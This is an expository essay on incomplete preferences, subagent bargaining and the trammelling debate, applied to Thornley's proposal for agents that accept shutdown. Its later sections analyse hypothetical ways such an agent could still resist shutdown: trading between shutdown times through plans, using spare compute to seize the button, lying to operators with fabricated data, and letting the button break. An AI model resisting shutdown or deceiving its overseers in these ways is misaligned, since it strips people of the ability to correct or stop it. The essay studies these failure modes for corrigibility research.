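The choice of disagreement point can change which option is selected. In another of their examples, a grant-maker considers projects worth (10, 10), (20, 0) and (15, 9) on two moral theories. If the theories have equal power and the disagreement point is the worst available result for each, (10, 0), Nash's rule selects (15, 9). Now a fourth applicant proposes pointless experiments on rats, worth (−50, 0). Nobody would fund this project, but it lowers the disagreement point to (−50, 0), and the rule then selects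 (10, 10). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recommend a disagreement point that ignores dominated options.

An agent whose subagents settle on weights therefore ends up with one of many possible completions of its preferences, and which one may depend on details of the bargaining unrelated to the merits of the options. If the subagents are only a way of describing the agent, there may be no fact about which weights they would choose. This makes it harder to predict a capable agent's preferences from the bargaining argument, but it is less of a problem for the claim that the agent will have *some* consistent set of weights.

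### Will the subagents want to bargain early?

Subagents can do better by bargaining before they know which problem they will face, but under some bargaining rules one of them may prefer to wait. If (8, 0) replaces (10, 0) in the second problem, separate Nash bargains are worth (3, 1.25) overall, while a joint Nash bargain from (0, 0) gives (4.5, 1.125). The second subagent gets less from the joint bargain, so it would rather wait to see which problem comes up.

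In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) considers rules that choose an undominated result from any convex set of possible utilities. His linearity condition in effect requires a rule to give the same expected result whether the parties apply it before or after the uncertainty resolves. He proves that only rules that maximise a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with fixed weights, can meet this condition. Nash's rule fails because its weights change with the problem.

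Perles and Maschler (1981), in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, set a weaker requirement. Under their rule, the parties always prefer an immediate agreement to waiting until the uncertainty resolves, so subagents that followed it would have no reason to put off a joint bargain. Subagents that use Nash's rule also have no reason to wait if they agree to treat their separate bargains as the disagreement point. In the (8, 0) case, this gives them (3.5, 1.3125), which is better for both than waiting.

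Once the problem is known, the subagents again need a binding agreement. Under the joint bargain worth (5, 1.25), the first subagent gets nothing in the coin example, where a fresh bargain would give it 2. If it has interests of its own, it will want to reopen the agreement. A single agent with two utility functions does not have this trouble, because it never prefers to leave an undominated plan.

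### Subagents with different beliefs

So far, the subagents have agreed about the probabilities. Critch and Russell describe two people, Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks the cake is 90% likely to be red and 10% likely to be green. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Neither cares about the colour.

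If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead bets on the colour, in effect, by giving Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects to win with probability 0.9, so the plan is worth 27 to both. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights cannot carry out this plan. If the weight on Alice's utility is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Outside that range, it gives the same person the whole cake every time. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, it is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to the favoured person, but it would still never give the other person the whole cake.

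The supporting-line argument still works before anyone sees the cake, as long as we calculate each person's expected utility with their own probabilities. To follow the resulting plan, the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to the robot's observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, her weight becomes 0.9 and his 0.1, and the robot gives her the cake. After three independent observations that each favour Alice this strongly, the ratio of her weight to Bob's would be 729 to 1.

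This rule resembles updating beliefs on evidence, and Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) make the similarity exact in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They show that an undominated plan is the best plan for a single agent unsure whether it lives in Alice's world, where only her utility counts, or in Bob's. The weights are its probabilities for the two worlds. They also built a simple agent of this kind and observed it settling bets between the people it served.

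Such an agent starts with a single objective, but its later choices do not fit a fixed utility function over who gets the cake, because the division it prefers depends on a colour that neither owner cares about. Harsanyi's fixed weights apply only if the subagents have the same beliefs.

For the parts of a single mind, the main doubt is whether their disagreement in beliefs would last. Critch assumes that both parties know each other's beliefs and still don't want to revise their own. Two people with different experience might be in that position, but subagents receive all the same observations. But an agent can be unsure about probabilities as well as values. Nau represents some such agents by a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility function. If we treat each pair as a subagent, differing beliefs are part of the agent's incompleteness.

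Differences in patience can also make the weights shift. Suppose two subagents start with equal weights, and each step of delay reduces a payoff to 90% of its previous value for one and 60% for the other. At the start, a payoff four steps away keeps about 66% of its value for the patient subagent and 13% for the impatient one, so the best plan favours the patient subagent by about five to one at that step. An agent that returned to equal weights at every step would depart from its plan. As the title of *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* indicates, the combined reward has to depend on more than the current state.

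### Fairness and the value of a toss

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. Suppose a planner can give a prize to Ann, give it to Ben, or toss a coin. If the planner cares equally about both, a weighted sum of their utilities ranks all three options the same. But the toss seems better than giving the prize to Ann, because it gives Ben a fair chance. The theorem assumes that the group's preferences satisfy Independence, the axiom under which mixing two lotteries with a third does not change how they compare. Under Independence, a planner who is indifferent about who gets the prize must also be indifferent about the toss. Diamond concluded that a group's preferences should not have to satisfy this axiom.

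Subagents that care about fairness could side with Diamond, and Nash's rule gives the same result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare two acts, given two equally likely states. One act gives (2, 1) in the first state and (1, 2) in the second, while the other gives (2, 1) in both. With equal weights, the two acts have the same total. But the first is worth (1.5, 1.5) in expectation and the second (2, 1), so with a disagreement point of (0, 0), Nash's rule favours the first because its product of expected gains is 2.25 rather than 2. The rule also strictly favours the fair toss over both (10, 0) and (0, 1) in the second problem. An agent that maximises the expected value of a single utility function can't strictly prefer a lottery to all of its prizes.

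The fair toss is consistent with Critch's result, because it maximises a weighted sum, with a weight of 1/11. But (10, 0) and (0, 1) maximise the same sum, so the sum permits the toss without explaining why the agent chooses it. If the subagents insist on a toss in every such problem, whatever the prizes, they are again bargaining over each problem separately, with the losses that brings.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that randomising captures what people want from a compromise. Someone torn between two charities may wish to split her donation, and would probably be less happy to toss a coin and give everything to the winner. Nash's rule treats these options as equally good if each theory values every dollar the same. The case for a toss is stronger when the parties are people, because each of them can complain about having had no chance. If the utility functions only describe one agent's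 mixed feelings, it is hard to say who would be treated unfairly without one.

A joint bargain also leaves much less room for objections based on fairness. When two subagents bargain over many problems together, they can reach any undominated result by tossing a coin in at most one problem. Suppose that, at some weight on the two utility functions, options tie in several problems. Switching between tied options trades one function against the other at the same rate in each of these problems, so the subagents can switch in one problem after another until they reach the division they want. Only the last switch may have to stop partway, which they can do by tossing a coin between the two options. In the two-problem example, Nash's rule from (0, 0) needs no toss, because each subagent gets the option it prefers in one of the problems.

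## Does an agent that keeps its plans behave as if its preferences were complete?

If an agent can randomise and never adopts a dominated plan, its plan maximises some weighted sum of its utility functions. By keeping to the plan, it does what some agent with a single utility function would have done. If that is true of everything it does, its preferential gaps no longer affect its behaviour. Petersen and Wentworth call the loss of gaps through a series of choices "trammelling", but disagree about whether keeping a plan is an example.

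Part of the trouble is that "as if its preferences were complete" can mean three things:

- **One course of action fits a utility function.** Some completion ranks what the agent actually did at least as high as anything else it could have done.
- **One plan fits a utility function.** A single function accounts for what the agent would do at every choice point its plan might lead to, including those that chance keeps it from reaching.
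- **All the agent's dispositions fit a utility function.** A single function accounts for everything the agent would be willing to do in any problem it could face.

If a resolute agent with incomplete preferences avoids dominated plans, what it does on any one occasion fits some utility function. Its plan does too, with minor exceptions, but its dispositions across all problems do not.

### Why one problem cannot reveal a gap

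An agent that trades the egg (A) for the album (B) and then turns down the soured egg (A−) acts like an agent that ranks the album highest. A ranking that ties A with B and puts both above A− fits everything the agent would have been willing to do in this problem. We can construct such a ranking for any problem without chance events by tying all the undominated options and placing them above the rest.

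Thornley accepts that resolute agents complete their preferences in this functional sense when they face a money pump. But he points out that an agent that reliably keeps the album may lack the other habits that normally go with preferring it, such as paying to raise the chance of getting it.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that people often defend completeness by saying that everyone makes choices in the end. It also describes how the statistician Leonard Savage dealt with the difficulty of telling indifference from incompleteness in 1954 by working with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is complete even for an agent with gaps in its preferences, because nobody prefers each of two options to the other, so it holds in at least one direction between any two.

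For such an agent, however, the relation is not transitive, because the agent can lack a preference between A and B, and between B and C, yet prefer A to C. A utility function requires a ranking that is complete and transitive, so always choosing something does not give an agent a utility function.

### What a plan settles

The weights that support a plan also support each part of it, for the same reason that every continuation of an undominated plan is undominated. There are three fairly minor exceptions. First, an agent that cannot randomise may choose an undominated plan that no weighted sum ranks highest, though its choice still fits some completion of its ranking of outcomes. Second, the agent may toss a coin between tied options, which is consistent with the weights but not explained by them. Third, in cases like the toxin puzzle, the chances depend on the plan itself.

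### Permissible, mandatory and chosen

Petersen and Eric Chen try to answer the worry about trammelling in a section they co-wrote for *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. They borrow Bradley's distinction between permissible, mandatory and chosen options. An option is *permissible* if the agent's preferences and decision rule allow it, *mandatory* if it is the only permissible option, and *chosen* if the agent in fact takes it. For Petersen, trammelling means that the set of permissible options shrinks as the agent makes more choices. Choosing one permissible option does not make it mandatory.

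Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up. But it was free to go either way when it set out, and it is now just carrying out the choice it made.

The same reasoning applies to single souring. An agent that has traded the egg for the album and follows Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, will always refuse the soured egg. The rule never permitted a plan that ended with the soured egg, so the agent has lost no freedom it had at the start, although it now seems to prefer the album.

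Petersen and Chen extend this to chance events. A plan specifies what to do in every contingency, so any later behaviour that looks like trammelling was already part of the plan the agent selected. If several plans were permissible at the start, the agent may follow through on any of them.

### Does this only move the trammelling to the start?

Wentworth replied a couple of months later that this definition of trammelling is unhelpful. He said he did not think he cared, in applications such as the shutdown problem, whether an option was mandatory or merely chosen. He pictured an agent following Petersen's rule as somehow picking one of the candidate plans at time zero and from then on acting as though it had complete preferences. All the trammelling would then happen at time zero.

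He supported this with a comparison. Suppose the gaps in an agent's preferences gradually closed, and nobody could predict which completion it would end up with. We would still say that the agent had been trammelled. So the fact that nobody can predict which plan Petersen's agent will pick doesn't show that it hasn't been trammelled.

Petersen gave two answers. One was that if several options are permissible, the agent does not mind moving probability from one to another, which is what Thornley's shutdown proposal needs. If only one is permissible, the agent will object to any reduction in that option's probability. He illustrated this with complete preferences, under which options that are all permissible have equal utility, so every lottery over them has the same expected utility.

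Petersen said that this was a bit simplified, and the comparison fails for some agents with gaps in their preferences. For example, the agent choosing between the egg, the album and the vase is permitted to choose any of the three, but would pay to make the vase more likely. So an agent can be permitted to choose any of its options and still care how likely each one is.

His other answer was that selecting a plan at the start is just one choice, and one choice does not make an agent's preferences complete. An agent that takes the album when it could have had the sweetened egg might take the sweetened egg if it faced the same options again. An indifferent agent might do that too, so we need a test to distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference.

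### Two menus that no completion fits

When a commenter asked for a case in which complete preferences could not represent the agent's behaviour, Petersen described two menus. One contains A, A+ and B. The other contains A+, B and B+, where B+ is the album with a dollar added. The agent has a gap between every version of the egg and every version of the album, so it may take A+ or B from the first menu, and A+ or B+ from the second.

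The table shows what each possible completion would allow. The ranking can leave out A because the agent never takes it when A+ is available.

| Where the completion puts A+ | Allowed from A, A+, B | Allowed from A+, B, B+ |
|---|---|---|
| Above B+ | A+ | A+ |
| Level with B+ | A+ | A+ or B+ |
| Between B and B+ | A+ | B+ |
| Level with B | A+ or B | B+ |
| Below B | B | B+ |
| *No completion: the agent has gaps* | A+ or B | A+ or B+ |

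Each choice the agent may make fits at least one completion, but no single completion fits taking both B from the first menu and A+ from the second. If the agent takes B when A+ is available, it ranks B at least as high as A+. Since B+ is better than B, the agent must then rank B+ above A+ and take B+ from the second menu. The agent's full set of permitted choices therefore fits no utility function.

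The test assumes that the agent's preferences do not change with the menu of available options. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains, Thornley makes the same assumption in his theorem so that he can talk about preferences without specifying the menu. Without this assumption, we could fit the agent's choices by giving it a separate complete ranking for each menu, but those rankings would not help us predict its choice from a new menu.

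Petersen thinks the reason to attribute preferences to an agent is to predict what it will do. If we decided that the agent was indifferent between A+ and B, we would be right about the first menu but wrongly predict that it was sure to take B+ from the second. The commenter agreed that incomplete preferences were useful for predicting an agent but doubted their value in designing one. He argued that if complete preferences could have produced any given behaviour, we should just build an agent with complete preferences.

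That depends on which behaviour the designer wants to reproduce. An agent with complete preferences can copy what the original agent did on one occasion, but it will not remain willing to take either kind of prize after someone slightly improves one of them. No completion in the table remains willing in this way for both menus. The commenter's argument is stronger if the designer cares only about what the agent will do under a single plan, since a complete agent could follow the same plan.

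### When chance picks the menu

Now suppose that the toss of a fair coin decides which of the two menus the agent will face, and that the agent chooses a plan for both beforehand. As before, the utilities are (11, 3) for A+, (2, 10) for B and (3, 11) for B+.

| From A, A+, B | From A+, B, B+ | Expected utility | Weights on the first function that support the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | A+ | (11, 3) | 1/2 or more |
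| A+ | B+ | (7, 7) | 7/16 to 1/2 |
| B | B+ | (2.5, 10.5) | 7/16 or less |
| B | A+ | (6.5, 6.5) | None |

The plan in the last row is dominated, because taking A+ from the first menu and B+ from the second is better on both functions. But that plan is the only combination of choices that would prove the agent has a gap in its preferences. An agent that avoids dominated plans will therefore never reveal the gap through its choices, even though both prizes on each menu remain permissible.

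An example that Petersen gave later in the discussion has the same feature, even though it involves no chance. The agent chooses between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both prizes. If we add up the utilities, the possible results are:

- A and A+, worth (21, 5);
- B+ and A+, worth (14, 14);
- B+ and B, worth (5, 21);
- A and B, worth (12, 12).

Only the last result is dominated. Petersen pointed out that no completion permits all three of the others. For instance, if A ranked equal to B+, then A+ would rank above B, and the agent could not end up with B+ and B. Getting both versions of the egg is best when the first function has a weight of at least 9/16, and getting both versions of the album is best when it has a weight of at most 7/16, so no weight allows both results.

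However, each of the three permitted results fits a completion. The excluded result, choosing A over B+ and then B over A+, does not, because it would require a ranking in which A was at least as good as B+, B+ better than B, B at least as good as A+, and A+ better than A.

Petersen and Wentworth are therefore both right about different things. The agent's permissible options show a gap that no utility function can reproduce before it adopts a plan, but its behaviour shows no gap while it follows an undominated plan. Two identical agents might adopt different plans, one favouring the egg throughout and the other the album, so someone who watched many copies could find evidence of a gap that no single copy showed.

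How much this matters depends on how much each plan covers. An agent that made one plan for everything it might face would behave much as Wentworth describes. If it instead planned for one problem at a time, it could take B from the first menu today and A+ from the second next year. Its preference gaps would remain observable in its choices, but it would also risk the losses that come from settling each problem separately.

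### What an observer could infer

Later in the exchange, Wentworth put his objection in terms of *revealed preferences*, the preferences we would attribute to an agent from its choices. Petersen's rule starts with one set of preferences and produces behaviour, and Wentworth wanted to know whether the preferences revealed by that behaviour would still contain a gap.

Petersen replied that choices reveal less than this suggests. Someone who picks A over B may prefer A, be indifferent, or have a preference gap between the two. If the options are uncertain, her choice also depends on what she believes, so we have "one equation in two unknowns". A single choice can show that she has a certain preference or that she lacks it, but often it shows neither.

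*Constructive Decision Theory* draws a related distinction between theories that describe people's tastes and theories that describe consistent choice. On this view, it would be strange for a theory of tastes to leave no room for indecision. Petersen's permissible options describe something like the agent's tastes, whereas Wentworth asks about its choices.

Wentworth agreed that a few choices usually leave an agent's preferences open but thought that the right series of choices could settle the question. Suppose an agent will not pay 10 cents to swap the egg (A) for the album, or 10 cents to swap the album for the egg. If it had a single utility function measured in dollars, the two would have to be within 10 cents of each other. Suppose it also refuses both swaps when the egg comes with an extra dollar (A+). Then the album is within 10 cents of A+ as well, so A and A+ can differ by at most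 20 cents. But the agent would pay nearly a dollar to turn A into A+. No such utility function fits all of these choices, so they reveal a gap in the agent's preferences.

Wentworth thought that we want an agent that accepts shutdown to show this pattern of behaviour. Petersen thought this was roughly right, subject to the exact conditions of Thornley's theorems. It remained in dispute whether capable agents that followed Petersen's rule could keep behaving this way. Petersen had not yet worked out how his rule would combine with the other principles in Thornley's proposal, but he saw no sign of a problem in his results.

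An agent with a gap may refuse these swaps but doesn't have to. Suppose, though, that one plan covers two of them. The agent is equally likely to start with A and be able to swap it for B, or to start with B and be able to swap it for A+. Each swap costs 10 cents, and a dollar is worth 1 on each function. Refusing both swaps is worth (6, 6), while accepting both is worth (6.4, 6.4). The plan to refuse both is therefore dominated, even though the agent could have refused either swap on its own.

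*Why not subagents* opens with Wentworth's retraction of his earlier view that an agent could refuse to swap two pizzas in either direction without following a dominated strategy. The calculation supports the retraction for an agent that might find itself on either side of the swap, but it assumes gaps that a large enough gain can close. If no improvement to the egg could make up for even a slightly worse album, accepting both swaps would not dominate refusing them, because the agent would sometimes end up with the album minus a fee when refusing would have left it with the album and no fee. Thornley's proposal for shutdown uses gaps of this second kind, which such improvements cannot close.

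### Options the agent never thought of

The argument that a plan already contains all the trammelling applies only to choices the agent considered possible. Petersen deals separately with agents that are *unaware* of some later options, meaning that they assign those options zero probability.

Under the extended version of Petersen's rule, which takes account of what the agent knowingly passed up, an agent that gave up the egg for the album always refuses a surprise offer of the soured egg. If it had foreseen the offer, it would have compared all three options at the start, and the soured egg would never have been permissible. But it did not, so it now faces a new problem with only two options, the album and the soured egg, and it has a gap between them. Because it always refuses, its past settles a choice that its preferences leave open. Petersen counts this as trammelling and asks how far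 trammelling can go.

His first result is that there is no trammelling if the agent discovers new choices but no new outcomes. For example, an agent that has taken the album might learn that it can keep the album or go on to another choice between the egg and the album. It may still end up with either one.

New outcomes can cause trammelling, but only to a limited extent. If the agent's preferences are transitive, its choice remains open between any options it cannot compare with one another, as long as it prefers no other outcome to any of them, even one that is not on offer.

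Petersen uses this to set a limit on trammelling. He divides outcomes into *comparability classes*. The agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but has a gap between any two in different classes. It prefers nothing to the best outcome in a class, so it can never have passed up something it likes more than that outcome, and its past choices never rule that outcome out. Its choice therefore always stays open between at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

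For instance, let one class contain A−, A and A+, and the other contain B−, B and B+. An agent that turns down A+ for B will refuse to swap B for A or A− from then on. It may still swap B for A+ if it gets another chance. No matter how many surprises it meets, it can still choose either option when offered A+ and B+.

Petersen presents this as a permanent upper limit on how far the agent can complete its preferences. The guarantee is fairly weak if the classes are large. In the example, only one of the nine pairings of a version of the egg with a version of the album, A+ and B+, is certain to remain open, and the agent might seldom be offered both. The result allows trammelling to affect the other eight pairs but does not imply that it will.

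The limit also requires comparability to be transitive: if the agent can compare x with y and y with z, it must be able to compare x with z. Many ordinary gaps do not meet this condition. On the illustrative utilities, the egg plus nine dollars is worth (19, 11), so the agent prefers it to both the album and the plain egg, but it still cannot compare the album with the plain egg. Outcomes then do not divide neatly into classes. The condition is easier to meet if improving an outcome in one class can never make it comparable with an outcome in another.

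All these results for unaware agents exclude chance events, which is their most important restriction. Petersen left problems that combine unawareness with chance for later work, citing a lack of time, but he suspected that including them would not change his main conclusions. He also suggested that readers who doubted his argument about plans could adapt the results to agents that know their decision tree.

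This works for trees without chance events. But the coin toss between the two menus shows that chance can make a plan restrict how an agent combines its choices, even when each choice remains open individually. The proofs do not cover such cases. When chance affects outcomes, the claim that there is no trammelling still depends on Petersen and Chen's argument about permissible plans, which is convincing only if we accept their definition of trammelling.

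### Forgoing a sure gain, or striking a bargain

Another commenter thought that single sweetening posed a dilemma for Petersen's agent. If the agent refuses to trade A for B because it cannot compare them, it gives up the sure gain of A+. If it accepts, the commenter argued, it does exactly what a group of bargaining subagents would do.

The commenter did not think this required real subagents, since a single agent could notice that its preferences divide into parts and trade the parts off against one another. On this view, Petersen was right that no commitment would improve on what his agent does, but only because the agent has already made all the worthwhile trades.

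Petersen answered that his rule allows the agent to end up with either A+ or B. The commenter objected that the rule still forces the first step. Because A+ is available later, the agent reliably trades A for B, even though it has a preferential gap between them.

The commenter is right about the first step, but that step does not show that the agent has started to prefer B to A. Without the later offer, the agent could keep A. A far-sighted agent that strictly preferred A to B would make the same trade to reach A+. The trade shows only that the agent can look ahead and prefers A+ to A.

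The agent also doesn't have to behave as bargaining subagents would. Petersen's rule allows it to trade A for B and stop there. With the illustrative utilities, this trade lowers the collector's utility from 10 to 2, so a collector with a veto would never agree to a contract that led to B for certain. Petersen similarly said that his agent might always choose one kind of option, always choose the other or switch back and forth, which does not look like two parties negotiating for a share of the choices.

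The commenter suggested that the agent might use its starting point to break ties, moving to A+ if it began with A and keeping B if it began with B. Such an agent would act more like the committee. It would also take whatever intermediate steps led to the best outcome of the kind it started with, which the commenter found worrying in an agent that is supposed to accept shutdown. But this behavior comes from the tie-breaking rule, and is not required by the agent's preferences or by Petersen's rule.

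Chance makes the dilemma harder to escape, because in the version with the coin toss and two menus, the agent can avoid a dominated plan only by coordinating what it would do on heads with what it would do on tails. The undominated plans are exactly the possible agreements that the subagents could not change to their mutual benefit. Some of these, such as taking A+ from both menus, give one subagent its favourite every time, and the other would presumably hold out for something better. So the agent's plan need not be one that real subagents would agree to, but it will still fit a single utility function.

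Petersen asked the commenter for a decision tree in which his rule caused no trammelling by his definition but still led to problematic behaviour. The coin toss between the two menus may be one. The agent keeps both prizes permissible on each menu, yet anyone who knew its whole plan could describe its behaviour with a complete ranking. Whether that is a problem depends on what the agent's gaps are for. It is harmless for someone who only wants the agent to avoid losses without having to decide how eggs compare with albums. It is more serious for a designer who needs the agent to turn down costly swaps in both directions, because that requires the gap to affect the agent's behaviour.

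## Would a shutdownable agent keep the preferential gaps it needs?

To accept shutdown, an agent has to refuse to make sacrifices to cause or prevent a press of its shutdown button. Thornley's proposal relies on preferential gaps for this, so it could fail if the agent's plans stopped those gaps from affecting what it does.

### Ignoring the chance of shutdown

A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, up to its shutdown. Thornley wants the agent to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips. Under POST, it may prefer a two-day life with ten paperclips to a two-day life with nine, but it must have no preference between either of these and a three-day life with a million.

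On Thornley's definition, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. He argues that this need not lead the agent to resist shutdown at random, because a capable agent never chooses outright between trajectories of different lengths. Resisting shutdown may make an early one unlikely and allowing shutdown may make an early one likely, but it could come early or late either way. The agent is therefore choosing between lotteries over the same possible lengths, and it may prefer one lottery to another.

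Timestep Dominance then requires the agent to choose one option over another if it is at least as good for every shutdown time and better for some, however likely each time is. Thornley's 2025 paper uses a similar condition called Neutrality. In his example, the agent would have to give up one paperclip to block the button, but doing so would make a late shutdown much more likely.

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
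|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would block the button, but one that follows Timestep Dominance leaves it alone, because leaving it alone yields one more paperclip than blocking it, whichever of the two times the agent is shut down.

Thornley derives the rule from the principle in his ice cream example, that an agent with no preference between some options won't pay to change their probabilities. The agent has no preference between the early and late results of leaving the button alone, because they differ in length. Blocking makes both results worse and otherwise only changes their probabilities, so the agent would gain nothing from it. Petersen's unpublished derivation relies instead on comparability classes. On his principle, an agent prefers a lottery that is at least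 as good within every class and better within at least one.

### Could trammelling make the agent block the button?

Thornley thinks the trammelling he concedes in money pumps is harmless for shutdown, because it turns preferential gaps into strict preferences but does not overturn strict preferences the agent already has, including its preference for leaving the button alone over blocking it.

This reply needs support, because filling gaps between outcomes can reverse a preference between lotteries, as it did with the egg, the album and the vase. The paperclip agent has a preferential gap between an early shutdown with one paperclip and a late shutdown with two. If it filled its gaps by counting paperclips regardless of when shutdown occurs, it would prefer to block the button.

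Thornley also argues that a competent agent will never face the choice that would fill this gap. To face it, the agent would first have to choose between a certain early shutdown with one paperclip and a certain late shutdown with two. At that point, it would give zero probability to a late shutdown with three paperclips. Later, when deciding whether to block the button, it would have to give that result a positive probability, since it is one of the possible results of leaving the button alone. But an agent that updates by conditioning on evidence can never raise a probability from zero. Thornley was not yet confident in this argument when he first made it.

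Thornley later gave a reason to expect competent agents to assign every trajectory length a nonzero probability. An agent that assigned some length zero probability would not change its mind even if God announced that its life would have that length. It might also bet everything it had against that length for no possible gain. He adds in a footnote that POST-agents have complete preferences in deployment. The gaps between trajectories of different lengths remain, but the agent actually faces only choices between lotteries that it can rank.

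By this argument, the agent is unlikely to fill its gaps by choosing directly between lives of different lengths. But it can also trade one shutdown time off against another by making a plan that covers several situations.

### A bargain between shutdown times

In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth described Thornley's agent as a group of subagents, each caring only about worlds where shutdown happens at a particular time. He also gave a simpler version with two subagents, one that always prefers that the shutdown button be pressed and one that always prefers that it not be. He worried that they would trade, so that the agent would try to cause a press in situations where a press was relatively good for the first subagent and prevent one where carrying on was relatively good for the second. Choosing a plan at the start would not help, because the subagents could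 make this trade before the agent chose the plan.

Petersen replied that his results do not depend on subagents, though he thought collusion between subagents would be the main initial obstacle to using them to build an agent with gaps. He also pointed out that Thornley's proposal has further requirements to stop the agent from simply picking between a press and no press.

To check whether Timestep Dominance is enough to prevent the trade, suppose an agent is equally likely to get a quick job or a slow job. The quick job pays 5 at once and nothing later. The slow job pays 1 at once and another 10 if the agent is still running. In either job, the chance of an early shutdown is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone. By paying 1, the agent can raise this chance to 90% or lower it to 10%. One possible plan is to raise it in the quick job and lower it in the slow one.

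| | Leave alone: early shutdown | Leave alone: late shutdown | Interfere: early shutdown | Interfere: late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick job | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow job | 1 | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| Average before the agent knows its job | 3 | 8 | 3.6 | 9.4 |

Within each job, leaving the button alone gives a payoff 1 higher than interfering, whether shutdown comes early or late. But before the agent knows its job, interfering is better for both shutdown times. The overall chance of an early shutdown is 50% either way, but if the agent plans to interfere, 90% of early shutdowns happen in the quick job and 90% of late ones in the slow job. The average payoff from interfering is therefore 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6 if shutdown comes early, and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 if it comes late.

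An agent that applied Timestep Dominance to whole plans would have to choose the plan to interfere. If it were resolute, it would then carry out that plan even though, in either job, it would strictly prefer to leave the button alone. So an agent following a plan can act against a strict preference of the kind Thornley relies on. The earlier proof that an undominated plan never requires this does not apply, because Timestep Dominance compares averages for each shutdown time, and the weight of each job in those averages depends on the plan.

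A designer could try to prevent this by training the agent to keep a plan only when it has no preference against doing so. The agent would then leave the button alone once it knew its job. But if it could pay 1 in advance for a device that interfered automatically, it would face a single choice between the two bottom-row averages, and Timestep Dominance would require it to buy the device.

In this example, the agent stops preferring the plan to interfere when the cost of interfering rises above 1.6, and it prefers to leave the button alone when the cost rises above 2.4. The example also depends on the agent being uncertain about which job it will get. The bargaining worry is therefore most serious for an agent that plans far ahead and can influence its shutdown at low cost.

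Thornley discusses a related case in which the agent treats its own survival as evidence. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late. Resisting gives it 0 if shutdown comes early and 10 if it comes late, because surviving after resisting would suggest it is powerful enough to make many more paperclips. Neutrality doesn't settle this choice, since resisting is worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late.

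Thornley expects such cases to cause little trouble. Surviving after allowing shutdown would also be good news, because it would suggest that people will let the agent pursue its goals. Surviving with hardly any effort would be stronger evidence of power than surviving with a lot, so the agent in his example prefers a feeble attempt that raises its chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 10.01%. Such evidence also matters less as the agent learns more about people and its own power. This last point also applies to the two jobs, but the one about feeble attempts does not, because in that case the agent gains by actually changing when shutdown comes.

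### When influencing the button costs nothing

Thornley's argument also needs resistance to make the agent worse off for some shutdown time, and no better off for any other. In an online discussion of the proposal, a commenter gave several examples in which it might not:

- The agent is working on a long-term plan whose quality matters only in the far future. It can divert computing power to seizing the button without losing anything if shutdown comes soon.
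- The agent has spare computing power and nothing better to do with it.
- The agent can avoid shutdown by lying to its operators, and making up data is cheaper than collecting it.
- The button will break without maintenance, and letting it break is cheaper than repairing it.

If an agent can resist shutdown using spare computing power, so that resisting leaves it neither better nor worse off for any shutdown time, Timestep Dominance does not rule out resisting. An agent that chooses at random between the remaining options will then sometimes resist. Lying is a worse problem if it saves resources whatever the shutdown time, because it is then the better option for every shutdown time and Timestep Dominance requires it.

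Thornley thinks resistance will almost always use resources that the agent could have used for its goals. He also suggests ways to discourage resistance further, such as refusing to trade with agents that resist, or training agents to dislike resisting. Even a weak and patchy dislike would help, and would be enough to break the tie when the agent has spare computing power.

He accepts that an agent may sometimes prevent shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. He proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This works well for the factory but less well for the lie, because operators who believe false data may see no reason to shut the agent down.

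The agent might also create other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the easiest way for it to create agents is to copy itself, and exact copies would be neutral too. To make capable agents that were not neutral, it would probably have to train them, which would be harder than copying and easier for people to notice.

### Choices that Timestep Dominance leaves open

The same commenter complained that the proposal lets an agent avoid trammelling but does not require it to. Let A and B stand for results with different shutdown times. Suppose the agent can turn a lottery of 10% A+, 40% A− and 50% B into one of 40% A+, 10% A− and 50% B−. The new lottery is better for A's shutdown time and slightly worse for B's, so Timestep Dominance allows either choice. For the gaps to prevent such trades, the agent would have to refuse even a huge improvement in A to avoid a tiny loss in B.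 The commenter doubted that an approximate learning process could produce such exact behaviour, and expected that nearly anyone would give up a dollar in B for a billion in A at even odds.

Another commenter feared that the rule would prevent ordinary investment. He argued that if he considered the possibility of dying at every moment on the way to the store, and did only what was best for every possible time of death, he would never go. Thornley answered that the rule does not forbid the trip, because going is worse for some times of death and better for others. The rule leaves open whether to go, so the agent needs a further principle to decide.

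Thornley proposes a rule called Neutrality+. The agent works out the expected utility each option would have if shutdown came at each possible time, adds up the results without weighting them by probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. In his example, one option earns the user $1 whether shutdown comes early or late, and an investment earns nothing if it comes early and $3 if it comes late. If a dollar counts equally at both times, the totals are 2 and 3, so the agent invests. It would do so even if early shutdown were 99% likely.

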